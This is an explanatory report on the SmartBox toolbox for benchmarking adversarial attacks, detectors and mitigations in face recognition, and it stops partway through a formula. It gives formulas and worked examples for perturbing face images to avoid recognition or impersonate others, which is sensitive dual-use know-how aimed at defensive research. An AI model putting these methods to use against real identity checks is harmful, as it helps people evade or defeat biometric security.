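# SmartBox: a toolbox for benchmarking adversarial attacks and defences in face recognition

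## What SmartBox is and why it was built

SmartBox is an open-source Python toolbox for testing defences against images altered to fool face recognition systems. Akhil Goel and Anirudh Singh, students at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university in India, built it with Akshay Agarwal, Mayank Vatsa and Richa Singh of the same institute. Goel, Singh and colleagues (2018) presented it in *SmartBox*, a paper at BTAS, an IEEE conference on biometrics. The toolbox includes code for attacking face images, detecting which images have been altered, and restoring correct recognition. Researchers can use it to run several defences against the same attacks on the same faces and compare their scores.

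### How a face recognition system decides

A modern face recognition system relies on a deep neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, the embedding. Training brings the embeddings of two photographs of one person close together and moves those of different people apart. To compare photographs $x$ and $y$, the system takes their embeddings $F(x)$ and $F(y)$ and computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

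$$s(x,y)=\frac{F(x)\cdot F(y)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert F(y)\rVert}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the two photographs as the same person. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020), a later study of defences for faces, sets the threshold for the face network ArcFace at 0.36. At that value the false accept rate is 0.1%, meaning that the system wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people. A higher threshold would stop more impostors but also turn away more genuine users, so an accuracy figure means little without its error rate. Researchers usually fix the false accept rate and report the genuine accept rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts.

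Face verification needs only one such comparison, for instance between a traveller and a passport photograph. Face identification finds out who someone is by comparing the new photograph with every face on file and looking for the best match.

These networks quickly became very accurate. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020), DeepFace, a nine-layer network from 2014 trained on four million face images, was the first to rival human performance on a standard set of web photographs.

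### Adversarial examples and the defences against them

Deep networks also have a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests miss. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer, and the change added to the original image is the perturbation. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ that changes the model's answer:

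$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{answer}(x+\delta)\neq\text{answer}(x)$$

The pixel values of $x+\delta$ must also stay within the normal range. In face verification, the answer changes when the similarity score crosses the threshold. Someone who wants to go unrecognised lowers the score between the altered photograph and their own on file, while an impostor has to raise the score against another person's photograph. Deb and colleagues consider avoiding recognition easier than impersonation because it succeeds more often and takes less computation.

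In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network and can calculate how each pixel affects the result. A black-box attack doesn't require access to the inside of the network. One common method is to train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one network to another.

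Defenders have two tasks, detection and mitigation. Detection means deciding whether an input image is clean or adversarial, and can be measured by the share of images the detector classifies correctly. Mitigation means restoring correct recognition despite the attack, by cleaning the image or changing the model, and can be measured by how much recognition accuracy it recovers. A detector doesn't have to help with mitigation to be useful, because a system can reject the images it flags, though this turns away some genuine users.

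### Why scores from 2018 did not compare

By 2018 researchers had published many defences, but each team chose its own test. Deb and colleagues list the images and attacks used to test several of them. In 2017 Gong and colleagues tested a detector on handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, against a single attack. MagNet, a mitigation method from the same year, was tested on the same two image sets but against three attacks. Agarwal, one of SmartBox's authors, worked with Richa Singh, Vatsa and another colleague on a detector tested on three face databases, against perturbations that fool a network on almost any image. Because the tests differed, if one of these detectors scored 95% and another 85%, readers could not tell from the scores which was better.

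A team also couldn't assume that a defence for pictures of objects would work on faces. Feature squeezing, for example, reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it. Vakhshiteh and colleagues report a concern from Goswami and others that this method suits large, detailed images but may fail on the small, low-resolution face crops common in face recognition.

For ordinary accuracy tests, researchers can compare algorithms directly by using a standard test set, as the website Face Recognition Homepage recommends under *Databases*. Comparison is harder for adversarial attacks, because two teams using the same faces can still choose different attacks and target networks.

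The clearest evidence of how much these choices matter comes from researchers who include Agarwal, Vatsa and Richa Singh, who also worked on SmartBox. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) measured how much such attacks harm face recognition. They used frontal photographs from two public databases, with 4,688 images of 293 people from PaSC and 858 images of 518 people from MEDS. They tested four deep systems without retraining them (OpenFace, VGG-Face, LightCNN and L-CSSE) and, for comparison, a commercial face matcher that does not use deep learning.

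Most of their attacks required no knowledge of the network. For the grid attack, they drew black lines one pixel wide from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. For bit noise, they picked pixels at random and flipped one or more of the three bits that most affect a pixel's brightness. They also covered the forehead and brows, the eyes, or the area where a beard would grow. In each test, they distorted a random half of the images. The table gives the genuine accept rate in per cent, at a false accept rate of 1%.

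| System | MEDS, clean | MEDS, grid | MEDS, bit noise | PaSC, clean | PaSC, grid | PaSC, bit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 24.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 43.8 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| VGG-Face | 78.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 |

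The same grid lines lowered VGG-Face's score by 28.1 points on MEDS and 51.1 points on PaSC. (Goswami and colleagues give 28.1 points as the drop on PaSC in their text, but their table lists that figure for MEDS.) The choice of network matters as much as the choice of database. On PaSC, the grid lowered L-CSSE's score by 18.1 points and LightCNN's by 35.5, though the two had started almost level. A team that tested only one network on one database could therefore have reported either a modest drop or a severe one, depending on which it chose.

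VGG-Face's result on PaSC also depends on how the accept rate is measured. Half the images were distorted at random, so about a quarter of the pairs should have consisted of two clean photographs. Under the old threshold, those pairs alone would have kept the genuine accept rate near 14%, but it fell to 3.2%. The grid lines probably also made the embeddings of different people more alike, so that only a much higher threshold could keep the false accept rate at 1%.

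Goswami and colleagues concluded that deep systems' performance drops more than the commercial matcher's when images are distorted. That holds for OpenFace, VGG-Face and LightCNN under both kinds of distortion in the table. However, the commercial matcher started at 24.1% on MEDS, so it could not drop far, and on PaSC, L-CSSE did better on images with grid lines than the commercial matcher did on clean ones. When a black band covered the eyes, the commercial matcher accepted no genuine pairs on either database, while the deep systems accepted at least some.

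One can also question whether a face with black lines across it is an adversarial example, since anyone can see the change. Vakhshiteh and colleagues sort face attacks into white-box and black-box but give these distortions neither label. Goswami and colleagues also tested two attacks that are adversarial in the stricter sense, DeepFool and universal perturbations, against VGG-Face on PaSC, and found that the simple distortions did about as much harm.

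To detect distorted images, the team first averaged each network layer's responses to 40,000 clean faces from another database, Multi-PIE. They then measured how far a new image's responses were from each average, and trained a classifier to separate clean from distorted images by those distances. They compared it with two existing detectors, using the same training and test images. On PaSC images with grid lines, their detector classified 99.9% correctly when it used VGG-Face, while the other two reached 85.1% and 85.7%. On MEDS the figures were 84.4%, 62.1% and 62.4%. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

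To reduce the effect of the distortions, they smoothed the image and then switched off the parts of the network that reacted most strongly to distortion. This raised LightCNN on MEDS from 41.6% to 61.3%, compared with 89.3% on clean images. VGG-Face on PaSC rose from 14.6% to 24.8%, compared with 54.3% on clean images. Across both networks and databases, the method recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the performance lost to distortion.

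To compare three detectors on equal terms, the team had to set up the two rival methods themselves. Any other laboratory with a new detector would have had to repeat that work. A shared toolbox removes much of this setup work.

### General toolboxes and a toolbox for faces

Toolboxes for adversarial examples already existed. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* lists three of them, CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as research libraries that attackers could also misuse. CleverHans provides ready-made attack code, which Deb and colleagues later used for three of the attacks in their tests. Foolbox is a "Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks", according to the title of its project page. The sample code there starts by loading ResNet-50, a network that sorts everyday photographs into fixed categories, and an image with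 its correct label.

IBM launched its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on 17 April 2018 with attacks, defences and benchmarking tools, and called it the first of its kind, according to The Next Web in *IBM’s new AI toolbox puts your deep learning network to the test* (2018). Sridhar Muppidi, the chief technology officer of IBM Security, told SC Media in *IBM Security launches open-source AI* (2018) that most earlier libraries "have only offered collections of attacks". The defences that IBM listed for an early release included adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones, and adding random noise to training data. Version 0.3.0 added a detector for a different kind of attack, in which someone tampers with training images to plant a hidden trigger in the network, according to IBM Research in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. LF AI, the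 foundation that took over the toolbox in July 2020, now counts 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in it.

These toolboxes did not focus on faces. A network for everyday objects picks one label from a fixed list, but a face verification system has no such list because it must compare people who were not in its training data. Researchers could still use the general tools, but they had to adapt them. Deb and colleagues, for example, rewrote the objectives of existing attacks so that the attacks would lower a similarity score instead of changing a label. They also say that detectors designed for objects often fail on networks that produce embeddings.

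SmartBox put attacks on face recognition, and methods for detecting and mitigating them, in one package. Vakhshiteh and colleagues list four detection methods in it, based on statistics of the network's filters, principal components of the image, artifacts that attacks leave behind, and the effect of removing noise. Deb and colleagues count SmartBox among the works that showed successful detection only when training and testing used the same small set of people. This is a serious restriction for uses such as border gates, where most faces are new.

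Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, call SmartBox "the first benchmark toolbox" of algorithms for generating, detecting and mitigating adversarial examples in face recognition. Three of the five (Richa Singh, Agarwal and Vatsa) also co-wrote SmartBox, so this is not an independent judgement. The claim is still plausible if read narrowly. IBM had already combined attacks with defences, so the novelty lies in doing so for faces and including detectors. The need for common tests remained two years after SmartBox, when Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) complained in *RobFR*, a later benchmark for faces, that the field still had no comprehensive evaluation of robustness.

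### The student project and what remains available

SmartBox was the first part of a longer student project. Goel and Singh (2019) completed the project report, *Adversary detection tool*, at IIIT-Delhi under the supervision of Vatsa and Richa Singh; its record is dated 30 April 2019. After the toolbox, they proposed a defence that reduces the hidden noise in an attacked image, and then a blockchain-based design for deep networks. Blockchain is the linked record-keeping method behind cryptocurrencies.

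In the blockchain design that Singh and colleagues describe, each layer of the network becomes a block with its own data, a hash function (which yields a short fingerprint of the data) and a pair of cryptographic keys. If someone changes the network's weights, the fingerprints no longer match, which reveals the change. SmartBox was built for a different threat. An adversarial example alters only the photograph, not the network, so a check on the weights would not reveal it.

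The project report is in IIIT-Delhi's online repository, but readers must request a copy, so the conference paper is the main published account of the toolbox. For their 2020 study, Deb and colleagues took the code for both the SmartBox detector and the earlier detector by Agarwal and his co-authors from a public GitHub repository. They replaced the training images with a much larger collection of faces and otherwise ran the code unchanged.

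## Preparing the attacked face images

For a benchmark run, the researcher chooses a set of clean face photographs and a network to attack, then computes an adversarial copy of each photograph. Goel and colleagues say in the SmartBox abstract that they took faces from the Extended Yale Face Database B and attacked them with DeepFool, gradient methods, an elastic-net attack and an L2 attack.

### The Yale photographs

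*The Extended Yale Face Database B*, the database's download page, lists 16,128 images of 28 people, each photographed in 9 poses under 64 lighting conditions. The database extends an older Yale set of 10 people. Researchers can also download cropped, hand-aligned face images of 168 by 192 pixels.

The same name refers to a second collection. A catalogue entry, *Extended Yale B Database*, describes 2,414 frontal images of 38 people, presumably the 28 new people and the 10 earlier ones. Researchers who report results on "Extended Yale B" should therefore state how many people they used. For SmartBox, Deb and colleagues list only "Yale Face".

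Everyone sat in the same poses under the same lights, so a researcher can vary one condition at a time, for instance by comparing evenly lit faces with faces half in shadow. Shadow also affects the attack, because a black pixel can't get any darker and any part of the perturbation that would darken it is lost.

The set is much less suited to measuring error rates. Its 28 people form only 378 pairs, however many photographs each person has. A single pair of lookalikes makes up 0.26% of those pairs, so it could determine the threshold for a 0.1% false accept rate. Deb and colleagues tested on 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of web photographs, which gives 1.4 million pairs.

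Studio photographs also leave out many conditions found in real use, such as hats, ageing and poor image files. Deb and colleagues found that their detector tended to make mistakes on clean faces in extreme poses and on attacked faces covered by something such as a hat. The Yale set has a range of poses, but a test on it would probably have missed the mistakes on covered faces.

### The network under attack

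The four kinds of attack named in SmartBox's abstract are all white-box attacks in their standard form. They use the network's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. Each attacked image is made for one network and may not work on another.

This matters for testing defences because a defender may not know which face network a customer will use. Deb and colleagues trained their defence with one network, FaceNet, and tested it on images made to fool another, ArcFace. They contrast this with earlier work, including SmartBox, that did not switch networks between training and testing.

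*FaceSec* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition systems, separates the attacker's knowledge of the network's design from knowledge of its training data. In its black-box tests, knowing the design helped the attacker considerably more than knowing the training data. Newer attacks are designed to depend less on such knowledge. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that trains several substitute networks from different starting points, so that the attacked images transfer better to other networks. A defence that works against SmartBox's attacks may still fail against images made this way.

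### Four attacks and what they keep small

Researchers compare the sizes of perturbations using measures called norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L1 is the sum of the changes with their signs ignored. A colour image has three input values per pixel, each between 0 and 1 here.

| Attack | Norm | Aim | Gradient computations per image |
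|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | Do as much harm as possible within a fixed limit | One |
| DeepFool | L2 | Find the smallest change that works | Usually a few rounds, each covering several possible answers |
| L2 attack | L2 | Find the smallest change that works | Often thousands |
| EAD | L1 and L2 | Find a small change concentrated in few values | Often thousands |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the one gradient method that Deb and colleagues list for SmartBox. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give its formula, which in this report's notation is:

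$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,l)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $l$ is the correct label. The attack moves every input value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* explains that the attack treats the loss as linear near the original image. It therefore needs very little computation, but a single step can fail when the loss curves sharply.

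Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard took a different approach in *DeepFool* (2015). They ask how far the image is from the nearest decision boundary, the line at which the network's answer changes. If a network has two possible answers and chooses between them by the sign of a score $f(x)$, each step is:

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

If $f$ is linear, one step reaches the boundary by the shortest route. For a real network the formula is only approximate, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the answer changes. When there are more than two possible answers, it estimates the distance to each boundary and steps toward the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use the method to measure robustness, by dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaging over many images.

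The "L2 attack" is most likely the one by Carlini and Wagner (2017), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Singh and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote SmartBox, cite that paper when they use the term. The attack minimises the perturbation's size and a penalty together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

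$Z_i$ is the network's score for person $i$, and $t$ is the person the attacker wants the network to identify. The penalty $g$ falls as $t$'s score rises above everyone else's, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how large a margin the attacker wants. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attack is so slow because finding a good value for $c$ requires repeating the whole optimisation several times.

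The extra computation produces a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner made three versions, each for a different norm, and tested them on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial examples that had stopped earlier attacks. Their attacks succeeded on every image. On undefended networks, they also needed less distortion than the earlier attacks.

The elastic-net attack comes from *EAD* (2017), by Chen, Sharma and colleagues. It adds an L1 term to the same objective:

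$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,g(x+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

With $\beta=0$, EAD is the same as the L2 attack. A larger $\beta$ sets more of the small changes to exactly zero, so the perturbation changes fewer input values. A detector that looks for faint noise across the whole face may therefore do worse on EAD images than on FGSM images.

SmartBox covers three of the commonly used norms. None of its four attacks limits L0, the number of changed values, for which Papernot and colleagues designed the JSMA attack. Goel and colleagues mention one-pixel attacks and universal perturbations in their introduction, but only as background, so this doesn't show that the toolbox includes them.

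### Why every result needs an attack strength

An example shows how much the size of the perturbation matters. Suppose a system uses a linear score, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and changes its answer when the score falls below zero. The image has 160 × 160 pixels, the input size that Deb and colleagues use, and three colour channels, so it contains 76,800 values. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the original photograph has a score of 1.0.

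An FGSM step of 0.03 moves every value in the harmful direction, so the score drops by:

$$76{,}800\times0.001\times0.03\approx2.3$$

That is more than enough to change the answer. A change of 0.03 is only about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, but many such changes add up. With a limit of 0.01, the score would drop by only 0.77 and the attack would fail. A report that "FGSM failed" would therefore mean little unless it also gave the limit.

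DeepFool goes only as far as the boundary. The squared length of $w$ is 76,800 × 0.001², or 0.0768, so each value has to change by:

$$\frac{1.0\times0.001}{0.0768}\approx0.013$$

Because all the weights have the same size here, DeepFool moves the image in the same direction as FGSM but stops earlier. Both attacks succeed, but the FGSM perturbation is 2.3 times as large, so it should be easier to detect and harder to repair. A filter could restore the right answer for the DeepFool image by removing a tenth of the perturbation, but it would have to remove more than half for the FGSM image.

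Even saving the DeepFool image could undo the attack. A change of 0.013 is 3.3 brightness steps, but an ordinary image file stores only whole steps. If the change is rounded down to three steps, it lowers the score by 0.90, which is not enough for the attack to succeed. Researchers who test the attacked image in memory could therefore get a different result from those who save it first.

Image size also affects how far an attack moves the score. A cropped Yale face in greyscale has 32,256 values. With weights of the same size, an FGSM step of 0.03 would lower its score by 0.97, not quite enough to reach the boundary. Step sizes are also comparable only on the same pixel scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, which some networks use, a step of 0.03 changes brightness half as much as on a scale from 0 to 1.

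The choice of attack also makes a large difference in real networks, which aren't linear. Deb and colleagues attacked ArcFace with about 485,000 same-person pairs from LFW and measured the structural similarity between the original and altered images, where 1 means identical. The accept rates below are at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

| Attack on ArcFace | Genuine accept rate (%) | Average structural similarity |
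|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 36.18 | 0.91 |
| FGSM | 26.23 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 4.91 | 0.89 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. It did far more harm than FGSM while altering the images less by this measure. A benchmark whose only gradient attack is FGSM could therefore make a face network look much safer than it is. The "gradient methods" in SmartBox's abstract might include PGD, but Deb and colleagues do not list it among the attacks used.

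A useful result for FGSM gives the recognition rate at several perturbation limits. The other three attacks can continue until they succeed, so their average perturbation size is more informative than their success rate.

### From a list of names to a similarity score

The published attack formulas assume a classifier with a fixed list of people. FGSM needs the correct label, and the L2 attack and EAD compare the outputs for different people. Face verification has only a similarity score $s(x,y)$ and a threshold, here called $\tau$.

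For someone who wants to avoid recognition, the FGSM formula becomes:

$$\delta=-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x,y)\big)$$

For impersonation, $y$ is a photograph of the other person and there is no minus sign. DeepFool's two-answer formula also works, with $f(x)=s(x,y)-\tau$. The photograph under attack can't itself be used as $y$, because an image's similarity to itself is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so FGSM would have no direction to follow.

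Fooling a classifier does not guarantee fooling a verification system. Suppose the embeddings of two people, Anna and Beth, are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. An attacker alters Anna's photograph until its embedding lies just past the midpoint between them, and a classifier that picks the closer person now labels it as Beth. But the photograph's similarity to both women is about 0.71, far above ArcFace's threshold of 0.36. A verification system would accept it as either woman, so the attack would succeed in impersonating Beth but fail to hide Anna's identity.

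Massoli, Carrara and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and found that attacks aimed at the embedding fooled face verification more effectively than attacks aimed at a classifier. Similarly, *FaceSec* found that systems that must handle people outside their training data were more vulnerable than those with a fixed list of people.

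This limits what a test on a small, fixed group such as the Yale subjects can show. If the attacks target a classifier, a verification system may withstand them only because they weren't designed for it. A higher verification threshold also makes it easier to avoid recognition, because the similarity score doesn't have to drop as far.

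## Detecting attacked images and restoring recognition

Next in a benchmark run, the researcher mixes attacked and clean images and tests whether a detector can tell them apart. The four detectors that Vakhshiteh and colleagues list for SmartBox check for different signs of an attack.

| Detector | What it measures | Needs attacked images for training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution filter statistics | Responses of the filters inside the network | Yes | May miss attacks unlike those in its training data |
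| PCA-based detection | Unusual values in the image's principal components | Usually | An attacker can avoid the components it checks |
| Artifacts learning | How typical the image's features are and how stable the network's answer is | Usually | Slow, and weak when attacked images resemble clean ones |
| Adaptive noise reduction | Whether cleaning the image changes the network's answer | Only to choose its settings | Misses larger perturbations |

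The SmartBox abstract gives no detection or mitigation scores, so the best evidence for most of these methods is in earlier papers. Those papers mainly used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and their scores may not hold for faces.

### Signs inside the network

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) proposed the first method in the table. Each filter in a convolutional network scans the image for a small pattern, such as an edge, and produces a map of its responses. The method summarises each map by its lowest and highest values, its quartiles and a measure based on principal components. In Li and Li's tests, the highest responses in the first layer tended to be weaker for attacked images than for clean ones.

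They pass these numbers to a chain of support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups. The first SVM uses only the first layer, and each later SVM adds the next layer. Images classified as clean leave the chain, and the rest go on to the next SVM. This saves time because most clean images leave early. However, an attacked image is caught only if every SVM classifies it as attacked. For the network AlexNet, Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of attacked images, so five stages would keep only about 86% (0.97⁵).

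The detector was trained on 45,000 clean photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and 2,000 images attacked with L-BFGS, an early optimisation method. The test set had 5,000 clean images and 2,000 attacked ones. The detector classified 90.7% of test images correctly with the network VGG-16 and 83.4% with AlexNet. If these figures cover all 7,000 images, labelling every image clean would have scored 71.4%.

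The same detector reached 97.3% on a type of attack absent from its training data. But those images were abstract patterns that people can't recognise as objects, which makes them much easier to detect than a face with faint noise. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites a far worse result from Carlini and Wagner, who found that the chain of classifiers had a false positive rate of 92% when tested against their L2 attack. SmartBox includes an L2 attack, so this weakness should show up in a benchmark run.

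Artifacts learning is most likely the method of Feinman and colleagues, which also looks inside the network but asks whether an image's features fit the answer. If the network identifies image $x$ as person $t$, the detector compares its features $\phi(x)$ with those of the training images of that person, $X_t$:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

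The constant $\sigma$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, while one three times as far away adds only 0.0001. A low total suggests that the image is unlike the training images. The detector also runs the network many times with random parts switched off, because the output tends to vary more for adversarial examples.

Liang and colleagues object that the density measure takes a lot of computation and may miss adversarial examples that lie very close to clean images. They also cite a test by Carlini and Wagner in which the uncertainty measure detected 75% of attacked images. Face recognition systems may also have too few photographs of each person for a good density estimate. The Yale database has 576 per person, which is enough, but a passport check may have only one.

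### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. In face photographs, the first components usually capture large differences such as lighting, while the last ones capture very small variations. A perturbation that is faint overall can still stand out in those last components.

Li and Li tested this on one layer of a VGG network, using 50,000 clean images and 4,000 attacked ones. The first two components didn't separate the groups, but in the last components some attacked images were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average, and a classifier based on those components was more than 99% accurate. Li and Li still rejected this detector because the last components hardly affect the network's answer, so an attacker who knows about the detector can remove the traces there without weakening the attack.

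It is less clear which PCA method SmartBox uses. Liang and colleagues list a PCA detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel and a method by Bhagoji and colleagues that trains a classifier on images reduced to fewer dimensions. A third candidate is the detector that Agarwal, Richa Singh, Vatsa and Ratha presented at BTAS 2018, the same conference as SmartBox.

Their detector targets universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to many photographs. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, it uses an SVM that receives either the raw pixel values or their PCA projections. Its developers tested it with four networks and two ways of computing universal perturbations, and found that this simple method could achieve high detection rates.

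The reason is easy to see for a linear SVM. If $v$ is the fixed pattern and $w$ the SVM's weights, the score of an attacked image is:

$$w\cdot(x+v)=w\cdot x+w\cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every attacked photograph, so the SVM only has to find weights for which this shift is large compared with the normal differences between faces. The four attacks named in SmartBox's abstract compute a new perturbation for each photograph, so there is no constant shift to find. Good results on universal perturbations are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against those attacks.

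Deb and colleagues took this detector from SmartBox's GitHub repository, but it may not have been one of the four detectors in the original toolbox. They report separate scores for the detector and SmartBox, and Singh and colleagues also describe the two as separate works.

### Adaptive noise reduction, step by step

The fourth detector, from Liang and colleagues, uses only the network's outputs. It cleans the image $x$ with a filter $T$, runs the network on both versions, and treats the image as adversarial if the predictions $C(x)$ and $C(T(x))$ differ. Liang and colleagues reason that a perturbation is more fragile than the object's own features, so cleaning should change the prediction only for an attacked image.

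The filter first measures the image's entropy, which shows how varied its brightness values are. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness $i$, the entropy is:

$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{255}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

For a colour image, the filter averages the entropies of the three channels. An image with 16 equally common brightness values has an entropy of 4, and one with 32 has an entropy of 5. Liang and colleagues use these two values as thresholds:

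| Entropy | Brightness intervals | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

The filter then quantises the image, replacing every brightness value in an interval with a single value. Suppose a face photograph has 64 equally common brightness values. Its entropy is 6, so the filter uses six intervals, each about 43 steps wide. If the filter uses the middle of each interval, values from 86 to 128 become 107, and values from 129 to 171 become 150.

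An attack that raises a pixel from 100 to 103 now has no effect, because both values become 107. But if it raises a pixel from 127 to 130, the result jumps from 107 to 150, a change of 43 instead of 3. If brightness values are spread evenly, this happens to 3 pixels in 43. The jumps then make up for the changes that disappear, so the average change is still 3. Quantisation alone therefore wouldn't weaken an attack on a linear network given such an image. Quantisation works much better on a black-and-white digit, where most pixels are far from the boundary between the two intervals.

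This helps explain why the filter also smooths images with high entropy. It averages each quantised pixel with 12 others in a cross 7 pixels high and 7 wide. Suppose that, after quantisation, half of the neighbours of the pixel at 127 have the value 107 and half have 150. The average is 126.8 for the clean image and 130.2 for the attacked one, so the difference falls from 43 to about 3. For each pixel, the filter then keeps whichever of the quantised and smoothed values is closer to the input, which here is the smoothed value in both images.

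The last step is to run the network on the filtered image and compare the result with the one for the original. If the network identified the attacked photograph as Beth but the filtered version as Anna, the detector flags the photograph. In face verification, the researcher can instead compare the decisions to accept or reject. Clean pairs that score close to the threshold could then cause false alarms, because a small change in the score could reverse the decision.

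Liang and colleagues tested the method on 21,673 adversarial examples and as many clean samples. It detected 95.0% of the attacked images and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. Most of the samples were handwritten digits, on which it caught 96.1% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of clean images. On photographs from ImageNet, it caught 90.7% and flagged 6.9%. Faces are closer to the photographs, so 6.9% is probably the better guide to the rate of false alarms on faces.

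The detector also catches fewer attacks when the perturbation is larger. When FGSM changed each value by one brightness step, the detector caught 89.6% of the attacks on the network GoogLeNet, but with two steps it caught only 78.9%. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, likewise describes the method as limited to very small perturbations and calls for more tests on iterative attacks. Liang and colleagues report good results for two iterative attacks, DeepFool and the L2 attack, but both look for the smallest change that works, which suits this detector. Attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount remain a problem.

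Although the method doesn't train a classifier on attacked images, Liang and colleagues used FGSM images of digits and objects to choose the thresholds and the smoothing filter, so these settings may not suit the Yale faces. A face mostly in shadow can have low entropy, and the filter would then reduce it to two brightness values. That could remove enough detail to change the recognition result for a clean photograph.

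### Repairing the network or the image

SmartBox's mitigation methods include adversarial training, which changes the network itself. During training, the researcher attacks each image with the current version of the network and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{average of}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,l)$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer part reduces the resulting loss. With FGSM, the inner part needs one extra gradient calculation, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. A ten-step attack requires about eleven times the compute of ordinary training. The network also usually loses some accuracy on clean images. In face recognition, this can mean rejecting more genuine users at the same false accept rate.

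Retraining protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. Li and Li note that researchers could almost always find new adversarial examples for a retrained network. The owner must also retrain each network separately, which is impractical for someone who buys a finished face recognition system.

A filter takes much less work because it changes only the image. Li and Li replaced each pixel in the detected images with the average of a 3 × 3 square. This raised accuracy from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, which is more lenient than a face verification test.

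Averaging works because parts of the perturbation cancel out. If nine neighbouring pixels each change by 0.03 in a random direction, their average typically changes by only 0.01, but if all nine change in the same direction, the filter removes none of the perturbation. A larger filter cancels more noise but also removes more detail. With a 5 × 5 square, accuracy fell to 68.0%.

Li and Li don't report how much the filter harms clean images. They avoid much of this harm by filtering only the images their detector flags, so a clean image loses detail only if the detector flags it by mistake. But the filter doesn't repair attacked images that the detector misses.

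### DNDNet and the blocked gradient

Goel, one of SmartBox's two student authors, later helped develop a very different defence, *DNDNet* ("Do not disturb Network"; Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020). It adds a layer in front of the network that blocks the gradient an attacker needs. Goel and Singh described the defence in the student project as reducing the noise in an image. DNDNet may not be that defence, because its main layer leaves the image unchanged.

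The layer computes a root, in their tests the cube root, of the difference between the image $I$ and a constant $a$ that approaches $I$:

$$L(I)=(I-a)^{1/3},\qquad \frac{dL}{dI}=\frac{1}{3}(I-a)^{-2/3}$$

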